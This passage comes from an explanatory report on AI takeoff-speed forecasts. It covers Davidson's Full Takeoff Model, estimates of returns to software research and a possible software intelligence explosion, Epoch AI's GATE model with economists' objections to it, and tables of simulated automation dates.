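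The main argument against expecting AI research to be automated early is that it also requires deep understanding and creativity, which may be among the last abilities AI acquires. The parts that are easy to check may also be the least important. A programmer can quickly find out whether an experiment runs correctly, but a research leader may wait months to learn whether it was worth running. If tasks such as choosing a direction and interpreting ambiguous results slow down the rest, automating most of the programming would speed up research only modestly. The reviewer concluded that the model overestimates takeoff duration if AI research is automated early and underestimates it if AI research is automated late.

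Since 2023, AI has become useful in programming sooner than in most other work. This supports Davidson's assumption for the programming part of software and hardware research, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of that research.

### When software progress could sustain itself

Once AI does all the software research, better software increases the number of researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* considers whether progress would then accelerate even if nobody made any more chips. Davidson calls such acceleration a software-only singularity, and later writers often call it a software intelligence explosion.

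Software progress speeds up if r is greater than one and slows down if r is less than one. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double cumulative research. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If r is 1.25, software has become 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as efficient, so the same chips now run about 2,400 researchers. They finish the next doubling in less than a year, and each later one is faster still. If r is 0.8, the chips run only about 1,700 researchers, who need more than a year. Including the penalty for parallel research changes the condition for acceleration to r × λ > 1. Historical data mainly constrain that product, so the conclusion stays the same.

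The table shows how much r matters if the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month. It assumes that r stays constant and that researchers always have enough compute for experiments.

| Returns r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 6 months |
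| 2.5 | 0.66 times | 3 months |

Even with an r of 0.8, software improves 1,000-fold in about two years because the first doubling is fast. The speed of the first doubling therefore matters as much as whether progress accelerates. If r stayed above one, software efficiency would become infinite within a finite time. But returns must eventually fall as algorithms approach their limits, and Davidson expected the acceleration to end after several orders of magnitude of improvement.

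His estimate of how long the first doubling takes starts from about 20,000 researchers doubling software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He assumes that ideas become 100 times harder to find before AGI, which raises the requirement to 4 million researcher-years. If AGI takes 10³² FLOP to train in four months, and a tenth of the hardware is then used to run AGIs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each, the developer has 100 million AI researchers. They would do 4 million researcher-years of work in 0.04 years, or about two weeks, although the report gives about one month.

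This estimate is cautious in some ways. AGIs would not need sleep, might think faster than people and could all be copies of the most productive one. Davidson guesses that these advantages would make them about 60 times as productive in research. But the estimate assumes that 100 million researchers could work in parallel without getting in each other's way. With a λ of 0.7, going from 20,000 to 100 million researchers would speed up progress about 390-fold instead of 5,000-fold.

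Davidson thought software progress would more likely than not sustain itself once developers had AGI, but his guess that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year did not depend on this.

### Whether experiments need more compute

AI researchers may run out of computing power for experiments before they run out of ideas. Someone who invents a new training method has to train models to test it, and some improvements appear only in large models. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, ten times as many researchers cannot run more experiments with the same total compute. Davidson also mentions training runs that last several months, and a developer cannot use improvements that require a new model until it has trained one.

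According to Davidson's summary of the Full Takeoff Model, physical compute for experiments limits software research in the same way that factories and machines limit other production. According to a footnote in the longer report, however, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from experiments. The two may refer to different versions of the model. If the footnote is correct, the simulation's very short software doubling times just before full automation are underestimates.

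Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, and the available estimates contradict each other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports two estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu. When they counted all the compute that AI companies used for research, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would let plentiful researchers replace compute almost without limit. When they instead counted how many experiments as large as the biggest training runs this compute could support, they estimated −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, researchers and compute have to increase together, and a software explosion on fixed hardware is impossible.

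The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and the bottleneck eases as progress continues. If researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the largest training run, experiments need more compute whenever those runs grow. Neither estimate comes from a period in which AI did most of the research.

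### Newer estimates of returns and algorithmic progress

Other studies have found faster algorithmic progress than Davidson assumed. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models and found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found a halving time of nine months in computer vision. Both halving times are less than a third of Davidson's 2.5 years.

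Tadepalli argues that a third measure, the compute needed to run a trained model, is more relevant to AI doing research because the supply of AI researchers depends on it. Most studies instead measure the compute needed to train a model. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the trend in running compute from the prices of models whose weights are public. After removing the effect of better chips, they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Their data covered only April 2024 to November 2025.

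The same group's study of the origins of algorithmic progress gives a much lower figure for one part of that progress. It leaves out the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. The remaining innovations made training only about 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 9 percent a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the price estimate and a sixth to each of the others, which produces a continuous rate of 92 percent a year, at which software efficiency doubles every nine months.

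This does not make a self-sustaining explosion much more likely, because research effort has grown faster too. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown 2.3-fold to 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous rate of about 86 percent. Dividing 92 by 86 gives returns (r) of 1.07, slightly below Davidson's 1.25. Other estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

| Study | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
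|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Computer vision, halved | 1.25 | 0.8 to 5 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
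| Tadepalli (2026) | Four measures of efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The result is very sensitive to what counts as research input. If compute for experiments counts as well as staff, input has grown at a continuous rate of about 115 percent a year, and Tadepalli's efficiency rate gives returns of 0.8, which implies that software progress could not sustain itself. If the forecaster instead uses research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which has grown by only about 23 percent a year, the returns are above four, which implies that software progress could easily sustain itself.

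### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli derives a condition for the period before full automation by separating the two ways in which software improves research. He defines *capability* as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* as the work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A software explosion requires both to rise fast enough.

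Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. If AI can do half the research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from Epoch's GATE, the company gets as much done as about 430 human researchers. If AI becomes cheaper to run but cannot do any more tasks, the company's output can never exceed that of about 590 researchers, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do more tasks but does not become cheaper to run, the limit is 1,100, because the same compute has to cover more work.

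The table gives efficiency returns as 1.07. To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. He assumes AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none above it. The horizon doubled every 131 days after 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. He uses the time skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how research work is spread across task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do.

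The estimated capability returns are about 3.5, well above the threshold of one. This estimate depends heavily on the longest tasks, and only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours. Fitting the curve to tasks longer than one hour would reduce the estimate to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research, so AI may take over long research projects more slowly than the horizons suggest.

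Tadepalli varied the inputs 200,000 times. Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceeded one in 49 percent of cases, only capability returns did in 37 percent, only efficiency returns did in 7 percent, and neither did in 7 percent. He does not treat 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends largely on the input ranges he chose. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of cases. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning everything else would remove 24 percent.

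His model omits compute for experiments, so a shortage of that compute could prevent an explosion that the model allows. The model also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only an improvement in efficiency, so it does not properly represent the view of forecasters who expect such judgement to cause an explosion.

### Measurements of AI's help to researchers

Controlled experiments have tested AI's effect on programming more than its effect on AI research. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks from their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them faster.

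The participants worked on large projects that they knew well, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and most tasks took no more than a few hours. AI may help more with unfamiliar code. The tools were also much weaker than those of 2026. METR repeated the study in late 2025 with 57 developers, but it considers the results unreliable because developers chose which tasks to submit and did not report their time consistently. The first study still shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, which is a reason for caution about companies' estimates of their own progress.

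Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures about their own research, and nobody outside the companies has checked them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This share is weak evidence of how much faster research became. If writing code took a quarter of researchers' time and AI did 80 percent of it, people could move a fifth of their time to other work. That would raise research input to at least 1.25 times its previous level, less any time they spent checking the code.

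Another Anthropic publication, by Favaro and Wright (2026), uses a measure closer to Davidson's share of tasks. They divided the company's work on AI models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, meaning it did that work under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic published only totals, so other researchers cannot examine the individual tasks.

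With Davidson's best guess for ρ, fully automating that 26 percent and moving the staff to other tasks would multiply research input by 1.35 to 2.5. The real gain is probably smaller, because people still supervise the work.

Anthropic's figures also allow a rough check on Tadepalli's capability estimate. The share of work that people led fell from about 99 to 74 percent in six months, a continuous rate of about 58 percent a year. His calibration implies that the share of tasks AI cannot do shrinks at a continuous rate of about 250 percent a year. With the lower rate and the same 46 percent attributed to software, his formula gives capability returns of about 0.8 instead of 3.5. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic measured what Claude did, while Tadepalli estimates what AI could do, and because six months is a short period. But if staff can hand over work only slowly, capability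 could limit an explosion as much as efficiency does.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Such a system saves researchers time but does not replace them, and people still decide what to investigate.

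These company figures describe different things, so they cannot show whether one developer's research is speeding up more than another's. A better test would relate AI's contribution to the resulting research output. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, which estimates directly how strongly AI progress responds to improvements in AI. They find that this feedback loop is not yet self-sustaining. Tadepalli's results are compatible with this, because he calculates whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent rates continued. The loop could become strong enough to sustain itself once AI does nearly all of the research, even if it is too weak while people lead most of it.

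## A later model in which investment is chosen: Epoch's GATE

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on AI grows at rates that Davidson chose in advance, regardless of the returns. In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), from March 2025, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and decides each year how much to spend on chips and AI research, knowing how much automation will raise later output. Investment is therefore "endogenous", economists' term for a quantity determined within the model.

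### From compute to tasks

GATE keeps Davidson's threshold rule but uses a simpler curve. Up to a starting point E₀, AI can do 10 percent of tasks. From there to the requirement for full automation, T, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute E:

share = 10% + 90% × (log E − log E₀) ÷ (log T − log E₀)

*GATE* sets T, the requirement for full automation, to 10^36.5 FLOP by default. It sets E₀ through a gap fraction, the distance in OOMs from E₀ to T divided by the distance to T from the largest training run at the start of 2025. That run used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10.8 OOMs below T. The default gap fraction of 0.55 therefore puts E₀ 5.9 OOMs below T, at about 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

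The initial 10 percent stands for work that computers did before recent AI. Epoch chose it partly because, in its production formula, that share fits the fraction of world output spent on computing in the 2000s.

E also includes the benefit of letting models think longer. If the largest training run is C and a model may use up to ι times as much runtime compute per task, then

E = C × ι^(1/m)

where m is the number of OOMs of extra runtime compute that replace one OOM of training. The defaults are 10⁵ for ι and 2 for m, so longer thinking is worth up to 2.5 OOMs of training, and a run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough for full automation. The hardest tasks are then extremely expensive. One AI doing the work of one person on them would need 10²⁹ FLOP a year, ten times what Epoch assumed the whole world had available for running AI in 2025. After a run of 10^36.5 FLOP, it would need only 10²⁴. The planner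 therefore has a reason to keep training larger models even when AI can already do every task.

GATE allows this saving on all kinds of work. That is generous, because Villalobos and Atkinson, whose estimates Epoch used, found savings above two OOMs only on tasks where answers are easy to check.

| | Full Takeoff Model, best guess | GATE, default |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Cognitive tasks, weighted by 2020 pay | All labour, including physical work, with every task equally important |
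| Unit of effective compute | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | FLOP with algorithms from the start of 2025 |
| Requirement for full automation | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10^36.5 FLOP |
| Threshold for 20 percent | 10³² FLOP | 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Gap from 20 to 100 percent | 4 OOMs | 5.3 OOMs |
| Training compute that longer thinking can replace | 1 to 3 OOMs, as an option | Up to 2.5 OOMs |
| Runtime compute for the hardest tasks | 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second |
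| ρ (substitution between tasks) | −0.5 | −0.65 |
| Spending on AI | Grows at assumed rates, faster after wake-up | Chosen each year by the planner |
| AI's role in research | Does a growing share of the tasks | None, except that higher output pays for more research |

The gap in the table is approximate. The paper's appendix gives the fraction as 0.55 in one place and 0.52 in another, and it measures the gap from 20 percent automation, while the formula starts at 10 percent. Depending on the reading, the gap from 20 percent to full automation is between 5.0 and 5.9 OOMs.

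The units also do not match. Epoch took its requirement from Cotra, who measured it in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but GATE's unit is FLOP with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, GATE's requirement would be about 10^38.9 FLOP in Davidson's unit, almost three OOMs above his. Its 20 percent threshold would also be higher than his.

GATE's results do not independently confirm Davidson's, because Epoch took the idea of the gap and the estimate of returns to hardware research from him. Epoch also cites his report among its reasons for the default gap, and calls the evidence for that default weak.

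### What the planner weighs

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital such as buildings and machines. It also divides computing power between training models and running them. The planner tries to maximize the long-run value of people's consumption, discounted at 5 percent a year. Extra consumption counts for less as people get richer. With the default settings, if consumption doubles, an additional dollar is worth about 37 percent as much as before.

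Buying chips quickly is expensive because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. In the paper's cost formula, adding chips equal to 10 percent of the existing stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price, and adding 100 percent costs ten times the normal price. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at 30 percent a year. Software improvements apply to every chip in use, while hardware improvements apply only to new chips.

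In GATE, ten times as much research spending makes progress only about 38 percent faster, because the model raises spending to the power of 0.14. AI does none of the research in the model, so GATE leaves out the Full Takeoff Model's research feedback loop. It keeps a loop through the economy, in which automation raises output and higher output pays for more chips and research.

### Growth at each stage of automation

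Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that growth in the default simulation could exceed 20 percent a year when AI had automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year, their definition of explosive growth, required automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected the tasks left to people to hold the economy back more. More negative values of ρ usually did not prevent the acceleration.

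They then switched on three optional restraints:

- Investors capture only part of the benefit of research, so the planner treats research as one tenth as productive as it is.
- The planner is unsure whether AI can automate everything, and gives a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three, growth was 12 percent a year when AI had automated 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

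These growth rates depend on how quickly AI takes over tasks as well as how many it can do. In GATE's production formula, if the stock of other capital stays the same, going from 10 to 30 percent automation raises output by at most 51 percent if displaced workers move to other tasks and 29 percent if they do not. The larger gain amounts to growth of 23 percent a year if spread over two years, but only 4 percent a year over ten. Growth above 20 percent at such an early stage therefore requires the planner to build computing capacity very fast.

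### The rejected forecast and the missing investment

The default simulation has the world economy growing 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this far too aggressive to be plausible, and they developed the three restraints in response. Epoch's announcement of *GATE* attributes unrealistic results partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when much of the work would also need robots or other equipment.

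The forecast also depends on spending that never took place. According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner's best choice for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about 24 percent of world output. That is about 125 times Epoch's own estimate of actual investment in computing, $200 billion a year. The planner invests this much because workers earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide and full automation would let AI capture much of it, so even a huge investment can pay off if it brings automation forward. Reducing the rewards of research barely changed the 2025 figure. Adding uncertainty about full automation lowered it to about 15 percent of world output, still far above actual spending.

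Potlogea and Ho do not know why the difference is so large. Companies might expect regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that robots will be affordable. They think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but say this has to be weighed against the harm AI could do. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see.

The mismatch weakens GATE more as a forecast than as a study of incentives. The planner's choice shows how much would be worth spending if the assumptions were true, and real investors could be too cautious to spend that much. But companies decide the actual computing capacity, and the early growth rates depend on it. Davidson's assumed growth in chip spending was also wrong, but by much less than a factor of 125.

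In its guide to the model's website, Epoch AI writes that the outputs are conditional on the chosen assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It considers GATE most useful for the general pattern of automation and calls the numbers much less reliable. The program that searches for the planner's best choices can also make errors, so Epoch advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

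### Objections from economists

The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) discussed the GATE paper in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Both put the chance of world growth above 20 percent in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell considered a case in which AI able to do all non-physical work arrives immediately. If a quarter of all work could be done remotely, nearly all of that quarter would have to be automated by 2027 to produce such growth, and there would be no time to build machines for the rest.

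They also tried different settings on the website. Lowering the gap fraction from 0.55 to 0.40 delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Fradkin found this suspicious because nobody knows the fraction's true value. With the most pessimistic settings available, growth still reached 10 percent a year in 2030. Benzell thought a useful model should allow for AI not taking off.

The gap fraction helps explain why pessimistic settings change so little. Because it is a fraction of the distance to full automation, a higher requirement also widens the gap. Raising the requirement from 10^36.5 to 10⁴¹ FLOP, the highest value in Epoch's range, is a roughly 30,000-fold increase, but it raises the threshold at which AI starts to take on new tasks only about 100-fold. With longer thinking, a training run of about 10³⁰ FLOP would reach that threshold. A forecaster who thinks even the easiest remaining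 tasks need far more compute than this has to lower the gap fraction as well.

Benzell also objected to the planner. Competing companies repeat much of each other's training, so he would divide training compute by five, the number of leading developers. He thought this might delay automation by only a year. He would rather let users set the saving rate directly, since full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. He also found it absurd to use one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, including pairs like trimming hedges and driving buses.

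In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub recommended the paper for a leading economics journal. He thought its treatment of hardware and software would become a benchmark, but he had a related concern about ρ. An AI that starts by doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, so how well AI and people complement each other should change as AI improves. He thought this could overturn some of the model's main predictions.

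Golub also questioned the assumption that larger models make complex tasks cheaper to run, since the largest models usually cost the most per token. That could still be consistent with GATE if a larger model needs far fewer tokens to finish a task, but he wanted the paper to explain this. He also doubted that companies necessarily do too little AI research, since they ignore dangers such as political instability and weapons accidents as well as some of the benefits to others.

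### Objections that GATE is too cautious

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the paper for Epoch, thought GATE underestimated AI. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money from automation pays for more chip factories. But he thought its assumptions effectively left out AI that works faster or better than people, including AI that could speed up research or the building of those factories. GATE also allocates no compute to research experiments, which he believed used more compute than training did.

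Potlogea and Ho concede that GATE cannot represent a software intelligence explosion in which AI improves rapidly while the economy grows at an ordinary pace. In the model, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000 percent.

Greenblatt's objections to GATE mostly concern how quickly AI improves, while Benzell's main objection concerns how quickly better AI raises output. Both could be correct, in which case AI would advance faster than in GATE and the economy would grow more slowly. So their disagreement about the direction of the error does not show that GATE is about right.

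### Limits the authors admit

The paper holds all technology outside AI constant, so AI in the model never helps to invent a new drug or a better engine. Epoch left out this effect partly because including it often makes growth accelerate without limit, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. As a result, the model's predicted growth is too low, especially after full automation.

Other simplifications in GATE probably make its forecast of automation too early. It leaves out training data, which may be hardest to collect for physical work, and it treats manual and cognitive tasks alike. It also leaves out laws that reserve some jobs for people, such as being a judge, and new tasks that people might take up. GATE does not model companies that compete and set prices, so it cannot produce wages or interest rates for economists to compare with real ones.

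GATE's reliance on effective compute is also a problem at very large scales. The paper cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. By default, GATE lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. Full automation would then take a run of at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP with the maximum help from longer thinking, which is inside that range, and 10^32.5 without it, which is above the range. If the delays are as severe as they estimate, more spending alone might not make a large enough run possible.

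## The dates and takeoff durations the 2023 model produces

In the Full Takeoff Model, investment grows at rates that Davidson chose. With his best guess for every parameter, AI could automate all cognitive tasks in 2044, about five years after it could automate 20 percent of them. When Epoch AI varied the parameters over 10,000 runs, half reached full automation by 2043, and the median takeoff lasted about three years. These dates are much later than those in GATE's default simulation, which has explosive economic growth within a few years.

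Other figures are also in circulation, and they don't all describe the same run.

| Run | Year AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Years from 20 percent to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess for every parameter | 2044 | about 5 |
| Median of the 10,000 runs | 2043.3 | 2.9 |
| Median of a second set of runs, with a lower training requirement | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| Medians in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* | 2045 | 3.6 |

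*Monte Carlo analysis*, the results table on the website Epoch built, gives the same figures as Davidson's summary, to the decimal. The 2045 date and 3.6-year takeoff in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, match neither set of runs. They are probably left over from an earlier version.

The website's best-guess settings have also changed. Users who kept the defaults later reported that the model gave full automation in 2040 and a takeoff of about 3.5 years. One possible reason for the change is the tradeoff between training and runtime compute. In his summary, Davidson leaves this tradeoff out of the 2044 run and estimates that including it brings the date forward by about five years.

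### How the runs differ

For most parameters, Davidson chose a conservative value that slows takeoff, a best guess, and an aggressive value that speeds it up. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a log scale.

The returns to software research, for example, range from 0.8 to 5, with a best guess of 1.25. On a proportional scale, the midpoint of the lower half is √(0.8 × 1.25) = 1, and the midpoint of the upper half is √(1.25 × 5) = 2.5. A quarter of the draws are therefore below 1, where software progress could not sustain itself on fixed hardware, and a quarter are above 2.5. The best guess is the median, but the average is about 1.9, so varying the parameters doesn't add equal amounts of optimism and pessimism.

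The training requirement for AGI is the main exception, with values taken from Cotra's distribution after adjustments that moved its median to 10³⁶ FLOP.

Davidson correlated the growth rates of investment in the model with each other and with the training requirement. He also correlated the requirement with the effective FLOP gap, because if AGI needs expensive, long-horizon training, it is more likely to arrive long after AI that can do 20 percent of tasks.

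Correlations like these make extreme results more common. When three growth rates each have a 10 percent chance of being very high, all three are very high in one run in 1,000 if they are independent, and in one run in ten if they always move together. Davidson thought he had probably overestimated the correlations, which would make the tails of his results too wide. But no parameter except the training requirement can fall outside the range he chose, which makes the tails too narrow.

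If a combination of parameters implied that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research, Epoch also discarded it and drew again until the parameters no longer implied this. It kept the same training requirement during these redraws, because Cotra had already lowered the probability of small requirements to reflect how limited AI was, and redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

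The rule mostly removes wide gaps when AGI is easy to train. On the curve in the model's code, the point where AI can do 1 percent of tasks is about 1.47 times as many OOMs below the full requirement as the 20 percent threshold is. The largest run Davidson knew of had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule limits the gap to 2.4 OOMs if AGI requires 10²⁸ FLOP, 3.8 if it requires 10³⁰, and 7.8 if it requires 10³⁶. The rule lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

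### The spread of results

The second set of runs uses a training requirement with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Percentile | Full automation, main runs | Takeoff in years, main runs | Full automation, lower requirement | Takeoff in years, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 2024.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
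| 80 | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90 | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |
| 99 | 2100 or later | 28.0 | 2100 or later | 20.0 |

Each column is sorted separately, so the run at the 10th percentile for date may not be at the 10th percentile for takeoff. The takeoff columns include only the 89 percent of main runs that reach full automation before 2100. The excluded runs are the slowest, so the table probably understates how often takeoff is long. In one place, Davidson's text gives the 90th percentile for takeoff as 11 years, but his tables and Epoch's both give 12.5.

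Lowering the median requirement by five OOMs makes the median date 9.6 years earlier, or about two years for each OOM. This matches his simpler calculation, in which effective compute grows by half an OOM a year.

AI cannot automate all cognitive work in 2026, which rules out the simulated runs in which it could do so by now. These are roughly 3 percent of the main runs and 9 percent of those with the lower requirement, and removing them moves each median only about a year later.

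Epoch's table also gives median dates for the steps along the way.

| Milestone | Median year |
|---|---|
| Wake-up | 2036.6 |
| AI could automate 20 percent of AI research | 2036.7 |
| AI could automate 20 percent of all cognitive tasks | 2038.3 |
| AI could automate all AI research | 2042.9 |
| First AGI | 2043.2 |
| AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043.3 |

The median dates for the two milestones, 2038.3 and 2043.3, are five years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years. They differ because the run with the median date for one milestone usually doesn't have the median date for the other, and because the dates include runs that the takeoff figures leave out. AGI and full automation are only about a month apart because there is nearly always enough computing power to run the copies of the AI.

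Takeoff looks longer in AI research, with a median of 4.3 years, because AI reaches 20 percent automation there earlier and full automation at about the same time. Another measure of takeoff, the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year, has a median of 2.4 years.

Takeoff is "slow" in 74 percent of runs, apparently by Christiano's definition. That definition compares successive doublings of world output, so a takeoff of about three years can count as slow.

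The median doubling time of world output falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years at five years before and 0.7 years at one year before. Data in the *Takeoff speeds report* show that the most recent doubling, up to 2019, took 19 years. None of the five doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before it. Davidson thought the simulated growth rates were too high, because the model assumes that firms use AI as soon as they can.

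### Why the median run is faster than the best guess

Takeoff lasts five years in the best-guess run, but the median across the 10,000 runs is 2.9 years. Davidson gives two reasons for the difference. First, the redraw rule shrinks the gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which takes 4.1 years to cross at the speed of the best-guess run (3.3 ÷ 4 × 5). Second, the simulations allow for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work, which brings the median down to about three years.

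About 15 percent of runs have a takeoff of less than a year. In most of these, the gap is small and developers are still using a small share of the world's chips when they start to cross it, so they can cover most of it by buying more chips. In others, AI has already automated much of AI research by the time it can do 20 percent of work in general.

The same 10,000 runs also contain a long tail of slow takeoffs. The average takeoff is 5.1 years, against a median of 2.9.

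### Which parameters matter most

To measure each parameter's influence, Epoch moved it from its conservative to its aggressive value while the others stayed at their best guesses. Davidson concluded that these matter most for the length of takeoff, in this order:

1. the training requirement for AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
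5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how much the tasks AI cannot do hold back research
7. how much training compute longer thinking can replace

The list does not include the growth rates of investment, although actual spending has already departed from Davidson's assumptions. These growth rates affect when takeoff begins more than how long it lasts.

The ranking for arrival dates would be different, because a change that shortens takeoff can delay AGI. When Davidson narrowed the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years, full automation was delayed by three years, because weaker AI had less time to help with research.

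Epoch AI itself calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected that one parameter's effect can depend on the values of the others, so testing it only with the others at their best guesses could be misleading. He wanted Davidson to average each parameter's effect over many settings of the others, and to test pairs of parameters together.

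The exponent λ sets the penalty for adding researchers. If it falls from 0.7 to 0.1, ten times as many researchers make progress only 26 percent faster instead of five times as fast. With the best-guess settings, this delays full automation by about five years. The delay is shorter with the aggressive settings, which reach full automation in 2027 anyway, and longer with the conservative ones.

Scott Alexander tried something similar in his 2023 review for Astral Codex Ten. Changing the training requirement easily moved the date, but he found it hard to stop progress from accelerating sharply towards the end. To stop it, he had to make extra researchers almost useless or let the remaining human tasks hold back nearly everything. The website's conservative settings also removed the acceleration, even after he reset those two parameters, so several smaller changes can together have the same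 effect. The acceleration is therefore more robust than any particular date, though it still depends on the equations that every run shares.

### Comparison with Bio Anchors

For the same training requirement, the Full Takeoff Model gives earlier dates than Cotra's. Davidson compared them at three values.

| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | Difference Davidson gives |
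|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

The last row contains an error, because 2062 and 2050 are 12 years apart. Either one of the dates or the difference is wrong.

Cotra's dates are for transformative AI, while Davidson's are for AGI, meaning AI that could automate all cognitive tasks, which is harder to achieve. The difference between the models is therefore larger than the table shows. Davidson attributes about six years of it to AI that speeds up research and economic growth before AGI, and about two years to faster growth in spending on training. Other changes in his model make AGI arrive later.

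Across the whole range of training requirements, the median date is 2053 in Bio Anchors and 2043 in the 2023 model. The dates of 2050 and 2044 assume a single value of the requirement.

Alexander found it awkward that Davidson's model gives a later date than Cotra's estimate, since it adds a force that speeds AI up and so should give an earlier date than Bio Anchors. Cotra had by then moved her estimate to about 2040, partly because of Davidson's work. Alexander also suspected that forecasters adjust their many parameters until the result looks reasonable, and the model's date of 2043 was close to what people in the field already expected. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no accepted figure for it to match.

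### Davidson's own probabilities

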